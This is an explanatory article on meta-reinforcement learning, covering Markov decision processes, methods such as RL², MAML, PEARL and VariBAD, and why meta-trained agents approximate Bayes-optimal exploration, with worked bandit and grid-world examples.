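# Meta-reinforcement learning across many tasks, and whether it can produce general intelligence without a fixed reward

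## Reinforcement learning on a single task, and what it holds fixed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, count playing Go and steering stratospheric balloons among the method's successes, but note that programs need a great deal of practice and learn only narrow skills. One response is meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a program on many problems so that it acquires a way of learning new ones. This section explains how ordinary reinforcement learning handles a single problem, as a basis for comparing the two methods.

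### The parts of a task

A robot starts in the bottom right corner of a floor divided into a ten-by-ten grid and has to reach a marked square in the top right corner. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) ran experiments on a floor like this in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, and the numbers below are theirs.

The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, here the robot's controller, and the *environment* is everything else. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. A robot's motors are therefore part of the environment, and so is the calculation of the reward, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to rewrite it.

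A *state* describes the situation at one moment. On the bare floor, the state is the robot's square, so there are 100 states. The *actions* are moving up, down, left and right. The *transition function* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The robot slips sideways on 5% of its moves. The *reward function* $R(s, a)$ gives the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The robot gets 1 for entering the marked square and 0 for anything else, so moving up from the square just below the mark has an expected reward of 0.95, because the move succeeds 95% of the time.

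A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The robot's policy is a table of 400 numbers. For larger problems, a neural network replaces the table. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the start until the robot reaches the marked square or a time limit. The robot then returns to the start.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

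$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Lehnert and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.9$. A straight run takes nine moves, and the reward comes on the ninth, so the return from the start is $0.9^8$, or about 0.43. A detour of two extra moves reduces it to $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The discount therefore gives the robot a reason to take the shorter route. An exercise in Sutton and Barto describes a maze robot that gets 1 for escaping, with no discount, and shows no improvement after a good deal of training. Every escape earns the same return, however long it takes, so the robot gains nothing by escaping faster. A penalty of 1 for each step would reward speed. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives another interpretation of the discount, in which the interaction has a constant probability of $1 - \gamma$ of ending at the next step.

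Put together, these parts make a *Markov decision process*, or MDP:

$$M = \langle S, A, P, P_0, R, \gamma, T \rangle$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described. If the robot's wheels lost grip as they heated up, the square alone would no longer be enough to describe the state, and the designer would have to add their temperature. A *task* is one such MDP, including its reward function.

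The objective for a single task is the expected return of an episode:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad p_\pi(\tau) = P_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the full record of states, actions and rewards in one episode, and $p_\pi(\tau)$ is its probability under the policy $\pi$. Training can alter only $\pi$ in these two expressions, and the task supplies the rest.

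Sutton and Barto justify expressing the goal as a number with what they call the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. They warn designers to reward the end, not the means, because a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

### Partial observability and stationarity

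So far the agent has observed the full state, but often it can't. Suppose the robot has only bumpers, which register a wall on any adjoining side. The 64 squares in the interior of the floor all produce the same reading, although the right move differs among them. A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers such cases by adding a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives the observation instead of the state. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation is usually inadequate, so the agent has to base its choice on its past observations and actions, which in practice requires some form of memory. Murphy notes that solving POMDPs exactly is computationally very hard, so practitioners approximate, for example with a recurrent neural network, whose internal state summarizes the past.

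The other standard assumption is that the MDP is *stationary*. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an MDP as stationary if the joint distribution of the next state and reward, given the current state and action, is the same at every time step. Objects in the environment can still move, but the rules governing them can't change. For example, a second robot can patrol the floor by a constant rule, provided that the state includes its position. The guarantees of the usual algorithms depend on stationarity. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that methods such as Q-learning may never converge if transitions and rewards keep changing, especially if they change quickly.

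The ordinary setting therefore keeps all of the following constant.

| Component | On the robot's floor | A change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| State space | The 100 squares | A larger floor |
| Action space | Four moves | A gripper with commands of its own |
| Transitions | 5% of moves slip sideways | Ice, on which half of them slip |
| Starting state | Bottom right corner | A start in the middle |
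| Reward function | 1 for entering the top right corner | The mark on another square |
| Count of success | Average discounted return with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Another discount, or a score for the worst episode only |

"Generalisation" has a limited meaning in this setting. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes classical reinforcement learning as learning within one MDP, where generalising means acting well in unfamiliar states of that MDP. For example, a robot generalises in this sense if it heads the right way from a square it has never stood on.

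### When the marked square moves

Suppose the trained robot drives straight to the top right corner, and someone then moves the mark to the bottom left. The floor is just as slippery, and the robot has the same four moves. As Lehnert and colleagues observe, moving the goal is equivalent to changing the reward function while keeping the transitions the same. The policy's only input is the robot's square, which carries no information about where the mark is, so the robot drives to the top right corner again and earns nothing. A better policy for the old task would not help, because it would only take the robot to the same corner faster.

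More training can repair this, but slowly, and the reason lies in what the agent has stored. Many methods learn a table of action values. The value $Q(s, a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and for the best policy it satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Ignoring slips, the move into the marked square has the value 1, the correct move one square further back has 0.9, the next 0.81, and so on down to 0.43 at the start. The robot follows these increasing values to the mark. Each value combines how the floor works with where the reward is, so when the mark moves, the robot can't correct the information about the reward without disturbing the information about the floor. It has to go to the old corner, find no reward, and lower the values there, after which the correction spreads backwards step by step. No increasing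 values lead to the new corner yet, so the robot can reach it for the first time only through random moves.

Lehnert and colleagues measured how many moves the robot made when the goal kept changing position. They moved the goal through the four corners in turn, every 100 episodes, and started the robot each time in the opposite corner, 18 moves away. Fitted Q-iteration, a standard method of the kind just described, averaged about 99 moves an episode, or roughly 10,000 moves for each new position of the goal, on a floor with 100 squares. Some of the extra moves were deliberate, because after each change the robot first moved at random and only gradually came to follow its learned values.

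Lehnert and colleagues compared this with a method that represents rewards separately from the policy's future behaviour. It writes the action value as a product, $Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$, where the vector $w$ gives the reward for each action in each state and the "successor features" $\psi^\pi$ give how often, and how soon, the current policy will reach each state and take each action there. When the goal moves, $w$ is out of date, but much of $\psi^\pi$ may still be useful. With this method, the average fell to about 35 moves. The separation is incomplete, though, because $\psi^\pi$ depends on the policy and the new task needs a new policy. When they left out the fresh round of random exploration and held the share of random moves at 30%, the robot learned the first goal but ran out of time on the later ones. It succeeded again only when a goal like the first came back.

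Adapting to a change in the transitions also takes a lot of training. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, trained agents in a small grid world where a key opens a door, and after five million steps changed which key fitted. Agents using PPO, a common training algorithm, needed an average of about 1.5 million further steps to recover, not counting the runs that didn't recover. The best exploration method that Balloch added to PPO reduced this to just under a million. In another experiment, lava that used to end the episode became safe to cross, which opened a shortcut, but agents using several of the methods did not reliably find it. Balloch tentatively suggests that the old route still worked, so no drop in performance pushed the agents to explore.

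Giving the robot on the bare floor a camera that shows the mark would not guarantee that it learns to go to the mark. The state would then differ whenever the mark moved, and the reward function, "1 for entering the marked square", would be the same function in every case. But *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the right one is visible. The agent was trained on images of randomly generated mazes in which a piece of cheese, the only source of reward, always lay in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent could still solve mazes as well as before, but it went to the upper right corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour either goal.

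The failure is only partial. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network from this line of work that had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the upper right. When the cheese was moved elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and to the corner in others. Variety in training also helps. In a platform game where a coin always lay at the far right of the level, Langosco and colleagues got much better results once they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels.

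### From one task to many

That remedy works because the robot can see the coin. On the bare floor, nothing shows where the mark is, so no table that assigns a move to each square can work for every position of the mark, however many positions the robot trains on. The robot would have to search for the mark, then remember in the next episode where it had earned its reward.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks. It repeatedly draws a task from a collection, lets the agent make several attempts at it, and adjusts the agent to improve its average performance across the collection. Beck and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal lies at an unknown point on a circle around it. After this training, the agent can adapt to a new goal within a handful of episodes, while an ordinary algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions.

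A robot that has trained on many positions of the mark may cope with a new position but still fail on ice, or when the task is to avoid the mark. Experiments have to establish which changes an agent trained across tasks can handle, and any claim that such training leads to general intelligence depends on the results. Another question is whether the reward is still fixed. Each position of the mark has its own reward function, so the robot no longer trains on just one, but someone still wrote those functions and chose the average used to score the agent.

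## How an agent is trained to learn across tasks

In meta-reinforcement learning, the designer supplies many tasks instead of one, together with a *task distribution* that gives each task $m$ a probability $p(m)$. Task $m$ has its own reward function $R_m$ and transition function $P_m$. Beck and colleagues note that in practice the tasks usually share their states and actions and differ in their rewards, transitions or starting states. If the mark on the robot's floor is equally likely to lie on any of the 100 squares, the distribution contains 100 tasks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game whose track is more slippery in some tasks than in others. Training needs only a way of drawing tasks, such as a program that places the mark at random, so the designer doesn't have to write a formula for $p(m)$.

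### Scoring a whole lifetime

Once the training program has drawn a task, the agent goes through $H$ episodes of it in a row. Together they form a *lifetime*, which many papers call a trial. Training raises a single number, the *outer score*:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_H}\left[\sum_{h=K+1}^{H} G(\tau_h) \,\middle|\, \theta, m\right]\right]$$

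Here $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts, usually the weights of a neural network. The record of the $h$-th episode is $\tau_h$, and $G(\tau_h)$ is its discounted return under the task reward $R_m$. The inner average is over chance events within a lifetime, and the outer average is over randomly drawn tasks.

Rewards from the first $K$ episodes do not count toward the training objective. With $K = 0$, the agent has to earn reward while it is still finding out what the task is. With a larger $K$, it can practice first, and Beck and colleagues observe that it can then take more risks to learn about the task. This suits a simulated robot better than a real one, which could damage things in someone's home while it practices.

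Unlike the single-task objective $J(\pi)$, the outer score adds up rewards across several episodes, and the agent can use what it found in earlier episodes during later ones. Training therefore favours a robot that remembers where it found the mark.

The agent is trained through two learning processes. The *inner loop* runs within a lifetime and turns experience of one task into better behaviour on that task. The *outer loop* changes $\theta$ after each batch of lifetimes to raise the outer score, so that the inner loop works better on average. Beck and colleagues point out that this approach shifts human effort from writing the learning algorithm to building the training tasks.

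### Three pulls on two arms

A small example shows what memory adds. A slot machine has two arms, and at the start of each lifetime a fair coin flip determines which arm pays 1 on every pull. The other pays 0. The agent gets three pulls, each a one-step episode, and rewards are not discounted.

Without memory, a policy is just one number, the probability $q$ of pulling the left arm. Its expected reward per pull is

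$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $q$ is, which makes 1.5 over the lifetime. More training cannot improve on this. A policy with memory also has to guess on the first pull, but the result settles the matter. If the arm paid 1 the agent stays with it, and if it paid 0 the agent switches, so it earns 2.5 on average.

| Policy | First pull | Each later pull | Lifetime total |
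|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both tasks, no memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Trained on both tasks, with memory | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Told at the start which arm pays | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last row corresponds to *multi-task* reinforcement learning, which trains one policy on many tasks and, as Beck and colleagues define it, gives the policy a true description of the current task. A meta-learner has to work out which task it faces, which lowers its score here by half a point, but it can handle tasks that nobody has described to it. Beck and colleagues add that a description may not help with a new task. If the tasks have arbitrary labels, a policy can't use an unfamiliar label to identify the task, but a meta-learner can still try actions and observe the results.

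The example also shows why the program should keep the agent's memory within a lifetime and clear it between lifetimes. If the program cleared the memory after every pull, the agent would be back at 1.5, because the second pull depends on the result of the first. Each lifetime starts with a new coin flip, so the previous lifetime's result carries no information about which arm pays now. Clearing the memory between lifetimes also makes each training lifetime start as a test will, with an unknown task and no experience of it. The weights $\theta$, which the program does not clear, can still store what is true of all the tasks, such as the fact that exactly one arm pays.

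The agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which the task is the hidden part of the state and one episode is a whole lifetime. The agent observes the current state, its last action and its last reward. In single-task training, the reward can go to the training algorithm alone, but here the agent also needs it as an input because the reward function is one of the things it has to discover. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested this on two-armed bandit problems and found that the agent's performance fell to chance when they removed only the reward from its inputs.

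### Recurrent learners

Wang and colleagues built their agent from a recurrent neural network, and so did Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*. Such a network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state $h_t$, from one step to the next:

$$h_t = f_\theta(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, h_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, h_t)$$

The hidden state passes from each episode to the next and resets only when a new task begins. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the lifetime as one long episode and adjusts $\theta$ to raise its total reward. The network has to acquire its own rule for learning from rewards, because a network that doesn't use past experience will score poorly across tasks that call for different behaviour.

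At test time the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes. Improvement within a lifetime without changing the weights is called *in-context adaptation*.

Wang and colleagues tested a visual version of the two-armed problem, adapted from an experiment on monkeys by the psychologist Harry Harlow. In each lifetime the agent repeatedly saw the same two photographs in changing positions, and one always earned a reward while the other earned a penalty. The photographs in the test were new to the agent. A successfully trained agent chose arbitrarily the first time and then picked the rewarded photograph every time, as the ideal policy does in the three-pull example. Training was unreliable. Even with the best settings, 43% of runs reached top performance with a two-layer memory, and 26% with a single layer.

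In another of their experiments, the agent had five pulls and eleven arms to choose from. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, in an amount that encoded which arm gave 5. The agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first and the best arm from then on, for an average total reward of about 20.5. Trying the ten arms one by one until the 5 turned up would average 11. The eleventh arm gives less on average than any other first choice, so pulling it makes sense only if the agent is scored over its whole lifetime.

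Duan and colleagues compared their agent, RL², with hand-designed algorithms for bandit problems, in which each arm pays out with an unknown probability. With five arms and ten pulls, it earned 6.7 on average, level with the best of them. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 439, while the Gittins index, a classical method, earned 464. To find out why, they trained the same network to imitate the index's choices, and it then performed equally well. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but the outer loop had not found it. Hoppmann and Scholz report that RL² did better when other researchers later replaced its original training algorithm with PPO, which also suggests that the original training limited its performance.

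Duan and colleagues also trained an agent to find a target in small mazes, which it saw only through a camera image. In their best run, the average length of a successful route fell from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second, so the agent was using what it had seen in the first. Occasionally it failed to retain the target's location and searched again.

This kind of agent needs little experience to adapt to a new task, but only after a great deal of training. For random MDPs with ten states, Duan and colleagues ran up to 10,000 rounds of training with a batch size of 250,000. The way the agent learns is also closely fitted to its training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of arms whose reward probabilities always added up to 1, so that pulling either arm gave information about both. These agents did better on such pairs than agents trained on unrelated arms,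 but worse on unrelated arms.

### Gradient-based learners

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept a standard learning rule for the inner loop and trained only its starting point. Their method, MAML, can use an ordinary policy without memory. In each new task $m$, the policy starts from the same weights $\theta$, runs some episodes, and takes a step that should increase its return:

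$$\phi_m = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_m(\theta)$$

Here $J_m(\theta)$ is the expected return on task $m$ of the policy with weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $\phi_m$ are the adapted weights. The adapted policy then runs further episodes, and the outer loop uses their returns to improve the starting point, with its own step size $\beta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_m J_m(\phi_m)$$

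In the simplest case this is the outer score with $H = 2$ and $K = 1$, because only the return after adaptation counts. By the chain rule, the gradient for one task is

$$\nabla_\theta J_m(\phi_m) = \left(I + \alpha \nabla^2_\theta J_m(\theta)\right)\nabla_{\phi_m} J_m(\phi_m)$$

The factor on the right is the direction that improves the adapted policy. The matrix of second derivatives on the left accounts for how a change in the starting point alters the adaptation step. Computing this term takes an extra pass through the network, and Finn and colleagues also tried a version that omits it and needs less computation.

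In the two-arm example, a good starting point is a weight of 0. Suppose the policy has a single weight $\theta$ and pulls the left arm with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, so at $\theta = 0$ it pulls each arm half the time. The basic policy-gradient estimate from one pull is the reward times the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen arm. If the agent pulls left and gets 1, the estimate is 0.5. With $\alpha = 10$, the weight rises to 5, and the agent then pulls left 99% of the time. If it pulls right and gets 1, the weight falls to $-5$. A starting weight of 5 would be much worse, because the agent would hardly ever try the right arm and would earn almost nothing in half of its lifetimes.

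This version learns nothing from a first pull that pays 0, because the estimate is then also 0 and the policy stays at even odds. With one update after the first pull, the agent earns about 2 per lifetime, compared with 2.5 for the policy with memory. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward of 0.5, lets the agent learn from a failed pull too, and Finn and colleagues mention baselines as a practical refinement. A person has to add the baseline, however, whereas a recurrent network can learn for itself that a 0 is as informative as a 1. Other researchers have let the outer loop learn the update rule as well.

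MAML starts each new task from a learned set of initial weights and updates them at test time. Each update requires new episodes from the current policy, and unlike a recurrent agent, a MAML agent cannot adjust partway through an episode. But Beck and colleagues argue that because the inner loop is a general learning algorithm, it can, under certain conditions, learn any task, including one outside the training distribution.

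Hoppmann and Scholz add that the method assumes that good weights for all the tasks lie within a few steps of one starting point, which is a strong assumption for a large network. They also report that the early layers of a MAML network barely change during the inner loop. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from features that already suit all the tasks rather than from fast adaptation.

### Task-inference learners

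A third family of methods separates the question of which task the agent faces from the question of how to act in it. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced a method of this kind called PEARL. It summarises the task in a short list of numbers, $z$, and the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, z)$ takes $z$ as an extra input. An encoder network estimates a probability distribution over $z$ from the transitions $c_1, \dots, c_N$ that the agent has collected, each of which records a state, an action, a reward and the next state:

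$$q(z \mid c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \Psi(z \mid c_n)$$

Each factor $\Psi$ is a bell curve computed from a single transition. The factors are multiplied together, so their order doesn't matter. This is reasonable in an MDP, where it makes no difference whether the robot found an empty square early or late.

In a new task, the agent draws a value of $z$ at random, acts on it for a whole episode, and adds the resulting transitions to its collection. For the robot, a value of $z$ amounts to a guess about where the mark on the floor is. The robot drives to that place, and if it receives no reward there, the encoder makes that guess less probable before the next draw. The weights stay fixed throughout, and the agent stores only these transitions or the distribution computed from them.

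PEARL's main advantage is that it needs less training experience. RL² and MAML, as originally published, learn from new episodes generated by the current policy and discard old ones, whereas PEARL stores its training experience and reuses it. The policy can learn from any stored transition, while the encoder learns from recent ones so that its inputs resemble those it will get in testing. Rakelly and colleagues report that PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods on six simulated control problems.

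The problem with eleven arms shows a drawback of acting on one guess at a time. An agent that guesses which of the ten arms pays 5, and treats that guess as true, will pull that arm and never the eleventh. Wang and colleagues found this with Thompson sampling, the classical bandit method that works by drawing guesses. It searched among the ten arms and missed the shortcut that the eleventh offered.

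*VariBAD* (2019) avoids the problem by giving the policy the whole distribution over $z$ instead of one draw from it. The policy can then behave differently when the task is uncertain, for instance by looking for information first. A recurrent encoder updates the distribution after every step, so the agent can adapt within an episode. During training, a second network, the decoder, predicts the task's transitions and rewards from $z$, which pushes the encoder to record what distinguishes tasks. Training therefore combines the reward objective with a prediction objective. At test time the agent uses only the encoder and the policy, and their weights stay fixed. On a small grid with a hidden goal, *VariBAD* came close to the best possible strategy for an unknown task, and from the third episode on it matched an agent that knew the goal.

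Hoppmann and Scholz compare the two methods on simulated robots. VariBAD adapted within a single episode, while PEARL could not solve some of the test tasks in its first two episodes. But PEARL used its training experience more efficiently.

### Imitating a learner

The test in which Duan and colleagues had a network copy the Gittins method suggests that the inner loop can also be trained by having a network imitate a good learner. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) does this with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. The procedure first runs such an algorithm separately on many tasks and saves each complete learning history, from the poor first episodes to the competent last ones. It then trains a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict each action in a history from everything before it.

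A learning history shows behaviour that improves, so to predict the next action well, the network has to produce a policy slightly better than the one in its input. Copying a finished expert would teach it only how an expert acts. In a new task, the network's own experience becomes the history, and its behaviour improves episode by episode with no change to its weights. In experiments with sparse rewards and with image inputs, the resulting agent needed less data to learn than the algorithm it had copied.

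The outer loop here raises the accuracy of prediction on saved data, not the outer score. Rewards are still used twice, since the original algorithm needed a task reward to learn each task and the saved histories contain the rewards it received. The main drawback is that someone has to train a separate agent on every task first to produce those histories.

### Where the methods stand now

All these methods date from 2016 to 2022. Hoppmann and Scholz treat RL² as the standard reference point for agents with memory, and describe how transformers have since replaced its recurrent network. One transformer-based agent, TrMRL, keeps the training scheme of RL² and changes little besides the network. Hoppmann and Scholz rank DeepMind's Adaptive Agent as the state of the art and describe it as a transformer version of VariBAD.

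MAML is still used where tasks are narrow and computing power is scarce. Hoppmann and Scholz cite applications in medicine, biomass energy and fault detection. They recommend gradient-based methods as a first choice when data are limited, as is often the case for a single patient. For problems that need very fast adaptation, such as autonomous driving, they favour agents with memory and task inference.

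The measurements behind such rankings vary by task. On a simulated robot that has to run at an unknown target speed, Hoppmann and Scholz report an average reward of about −150 for MAML and about −25 for RL², VariBAD and TrMRL, where 0 would be perfect. But on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, MAML succeeded almost every time, TrMRL succeeded about half the time, and VariBAD fluctuated between 50% and 80%. Many of these figures come from the paper that introduced TrMRL, and Hoppmann and Scholz complain that researchers use different benchmarks and measures of success.

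As models have grown, the balance has also shifted toward methods that adapt without gradient steps. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) consider that gradient steps within a lifetime might take too much compute for a language model, given its many weights, so they let the model adapt through the text in its context.

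## What the trained agent computes when the task is unknown or changes

An agent with memory can find out which task it faces and act accordingly. For any task distribution, the best way to do this is the optimal solution to a single decision problem that covers the whole distribution. Theory and experiments on small problems suggest that ordinary meta-training pushes agents toward this solution.

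### The task as a hidden part of the state

Beck and colleagues write the full state of the meta-learner's POMDP at step $t$ as the pair $(m, s_t)$, where $m$ is the hidden task and $s_t$ is the state within that task. This one POMDP covers the whole task distribution and has a single reward function, $R((m, s), a) = R_m(s, a)$, which is relevant to whether using many tasks can remove the need for a fixed reward.

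In a POMDP, the best policy needs to know only the current observation and how probable each hidden possibility is, given everything observed so far. These probabilities form the *belief*. Here the belief $b_t(m)$ is the probability that the task is $m$. It starts at $p(m)$, and Bayes' rule updates it after every step:

$$b_{t+1}(m) = \frac{b_t(m)\; p_m(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\sum_{m'} b_t(m')\; p_{m'}(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

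The factor $p_m(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that task $m$ produces the reward and next state the agent just observed. The policy cannot see $m$, so the probability that the agent chose $a_t$ is the same for every task and cancels.

The belief starts at 1/100 for each square on the robot's floor. If the robot earns nothing in the first square it enters, the belief for that square falls to 0 and the belief for each of the other 99 rises to 1/99. When the robot earns a reward, the belief for the square it is in rises to 1.

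The pair $(s_t, b_t)$ contains nothing hidden, so it can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP, the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*. Let $V_n(s, b)$ be the highest expected total reward, without discounting, when $n$ steps of the lifetime remain. Then $V_0 = 0$ and

$$V_n(s, b) = \max_a \sum_m b(m) \sum_{r, s'} p_m(r, s' \mid s, a)\left[r + V_{n-1}(s', b')\right]$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the update. The *Bayes-adaptive policy* always takes the action that achieves this maximum. It has the highest expected return of any policy when the task is unknown and its prior probabilities are those of the task distribution. Many papers call it Bayes-optimal. If every episode counts and there is no discount, the outer score is the same expected return, so no agent can beat this policy on average.

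The updated belief $b'$ inside the brackets gives exploration its value. An action that yields little reward now can be the best one if it changes the belief in a way that improves later choices. The equation contains no separate bonus for novelty.

Like other POMDPs, this one can rarely be solved exactly, because the number of possible beliefs grows very quickly with the number of tasks and steps. Beck and colleagues note that recurrent agents work directly from the history, while task-inference agents approximate the belief.

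### When exploring pays

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms on each of three pulls. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. The risky arm gives 1 on every pull in a fraction $p$ of the tasks and 0 on every pull in the rest. The agent has learned all this in training, but it isn't told which kind of task it is in.

Playing safe throughout earns $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. An agent that tries the risky arm first learns everything from one pull. If the arm pays, the agent stays with it and earns 3. If not, it switches to the safe arm and earns $0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$. The average is

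$$3p + 1.2(1 - p) = 1.2 + 1.8p$$

At $p = 0.5$ this comes to 2.1, so the Bayes-adaptive policy starts with the risky arm. At $p = 0.2$ it comes to 1.56, so the policy never pulls that arm. The two options have equal value at $p = 1/3$.

The expected reward from the first risky pull is $p$, so when $p is between 1/3 and 0.6, the agent accepts a lower expected reward on that pull in exchange for information. The threshold falls as the lifetime gets longer, because the agent has more time to use a good discovery. With $H$ pulls, the threshold is $0.6/(0.4H + 0.6)$, which is 0.13 for ten pulls and about 0.015 for a hundred.

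An agent trained at $p = 0.5$ would look curious and one trained at $p = 0.2$ would look cautious, even if the designer used the same network and training algorithm for both. The curiosity comes from the task distribution and the length of the lifetime, and it isn't guaranteed outside them. If the agent trained at $p = 0.2$ moves to a world where the risky arm nearly always pays, it will keep pulling the safe arm and never discover this.

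### Why ordinary training approximates this policy

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that the way meta-training generates experience leads it to approximate the Bayes-adaptive policy, even though it never calculates a belief or solves the equation for $V_n$.

Suppose an arm yields a reward 80% of the time in half of the tasks and 20% of the time in the other half. In 1,000 training lifetimes, the first pull yields a reward about 400 times in the good half and 100 times in the bad half. Among those 500 lifetimes, the second pull yields a reward about $320 + 20 = 340$ times, or 68%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After one success, the probability that the arm is good rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. A network that only learns how often a reward follows a first success will therefore predict 68%, even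 without labels for which arms are good.

In general, if $x_{<t}$ is everything observed before step $t$, the next observation in the training data has the probability

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_m P(x_t \mid m, x_{<t})\, P(m \mid x_{<t})$$

The last factor is the belief. Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as already filtered by Bayes' rule. Fitting a network to these data replaces a hard inference problem with ordinary curve fitting. The predictor with the lowest expected error, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave each outcome, is exactly the Bayesian one.

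A network can't learn to choose actions just by copying its data, because the data don't contain the best policy. In Ortega and colleagues' procedure, the network estimates the total reward that will follow from each action. Training moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimate at the next step. The agent acts at random at first and gradually shifts to the actions with the highest estimates. The network receives the history but not $m$, so each estimate becomes an average over all the tasks that could have produced that history, weighted by their probabilities, as in the equation for $V_n$. With the risky arm at $p = 0.2$, the estimate for trying it first settles at 1.56, below the 1.8 for playing safe. Ortega and colleagues add that policy-gradient methods, the kind used to train the original RL², would also work.

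Ortega and colleagues also describe a different outer loop, which produces a different policy by training the network to imitate an expert that knows the task. In the example, the expert pulls the risky arm whenever it pays, so the network learns to pull it with probability $p$, which is Thompson sampling. At $p = 0.5$, this earns an average of 1.96, compared with 2.1 for the Bayes-adaptive policy. At $p = 0.2$, it earns 1.65, compared with 1.8 for playing safe. The expert never needs to explore, so the network has no examples of exploring to gain information.

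The argument rests on conditions that may fail in practice. The true task must be one that training could have produced. The network must be able to represent the best policy, with enough memory for what that policy must track. If the exact order of all events matters, the number of histories the network must tell apart grows exponentially with the length of the lifetime. Training must also reach the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption".

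### Comparing trained networks with exact solutions

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the argument on 14 problems with exact solutions. In ten, the network had to predict the next item in a random sequence, such as the flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each lifetime lasted 20 steps. The recurrent networks trained for 10 million steps on each prediction problem and 100 million on each bandit, with ten separate runs per problem.

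The exact solutions are short programs. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, the best predictor counts heads and tails, and after $n$ flips predicts heads with probability $(n_{\text{heads}} + 1)/(n + 2)$. After three heads and one tail, that is 4/6, about 0.67. For the bandits, Mikulik and colleagues used Gittins indices, which give each arm a score that combines its expected reward with the value of learning more about it.

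They measured how far the network's probabilities were from the exact ones on the prediction problems. For the bandits, they compared the rewards earned, because two optimal players can make different choices when the arms are equally good. They found the trained networks "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact solutions over 500 test lifetimes for each problem. The separate runs differed early in training but converged on the same behaviour. Performance dropped sharply when they replaced the recurrent network with one that saw only the last few steps, as expected from the theory for an agent that can't remember enough.

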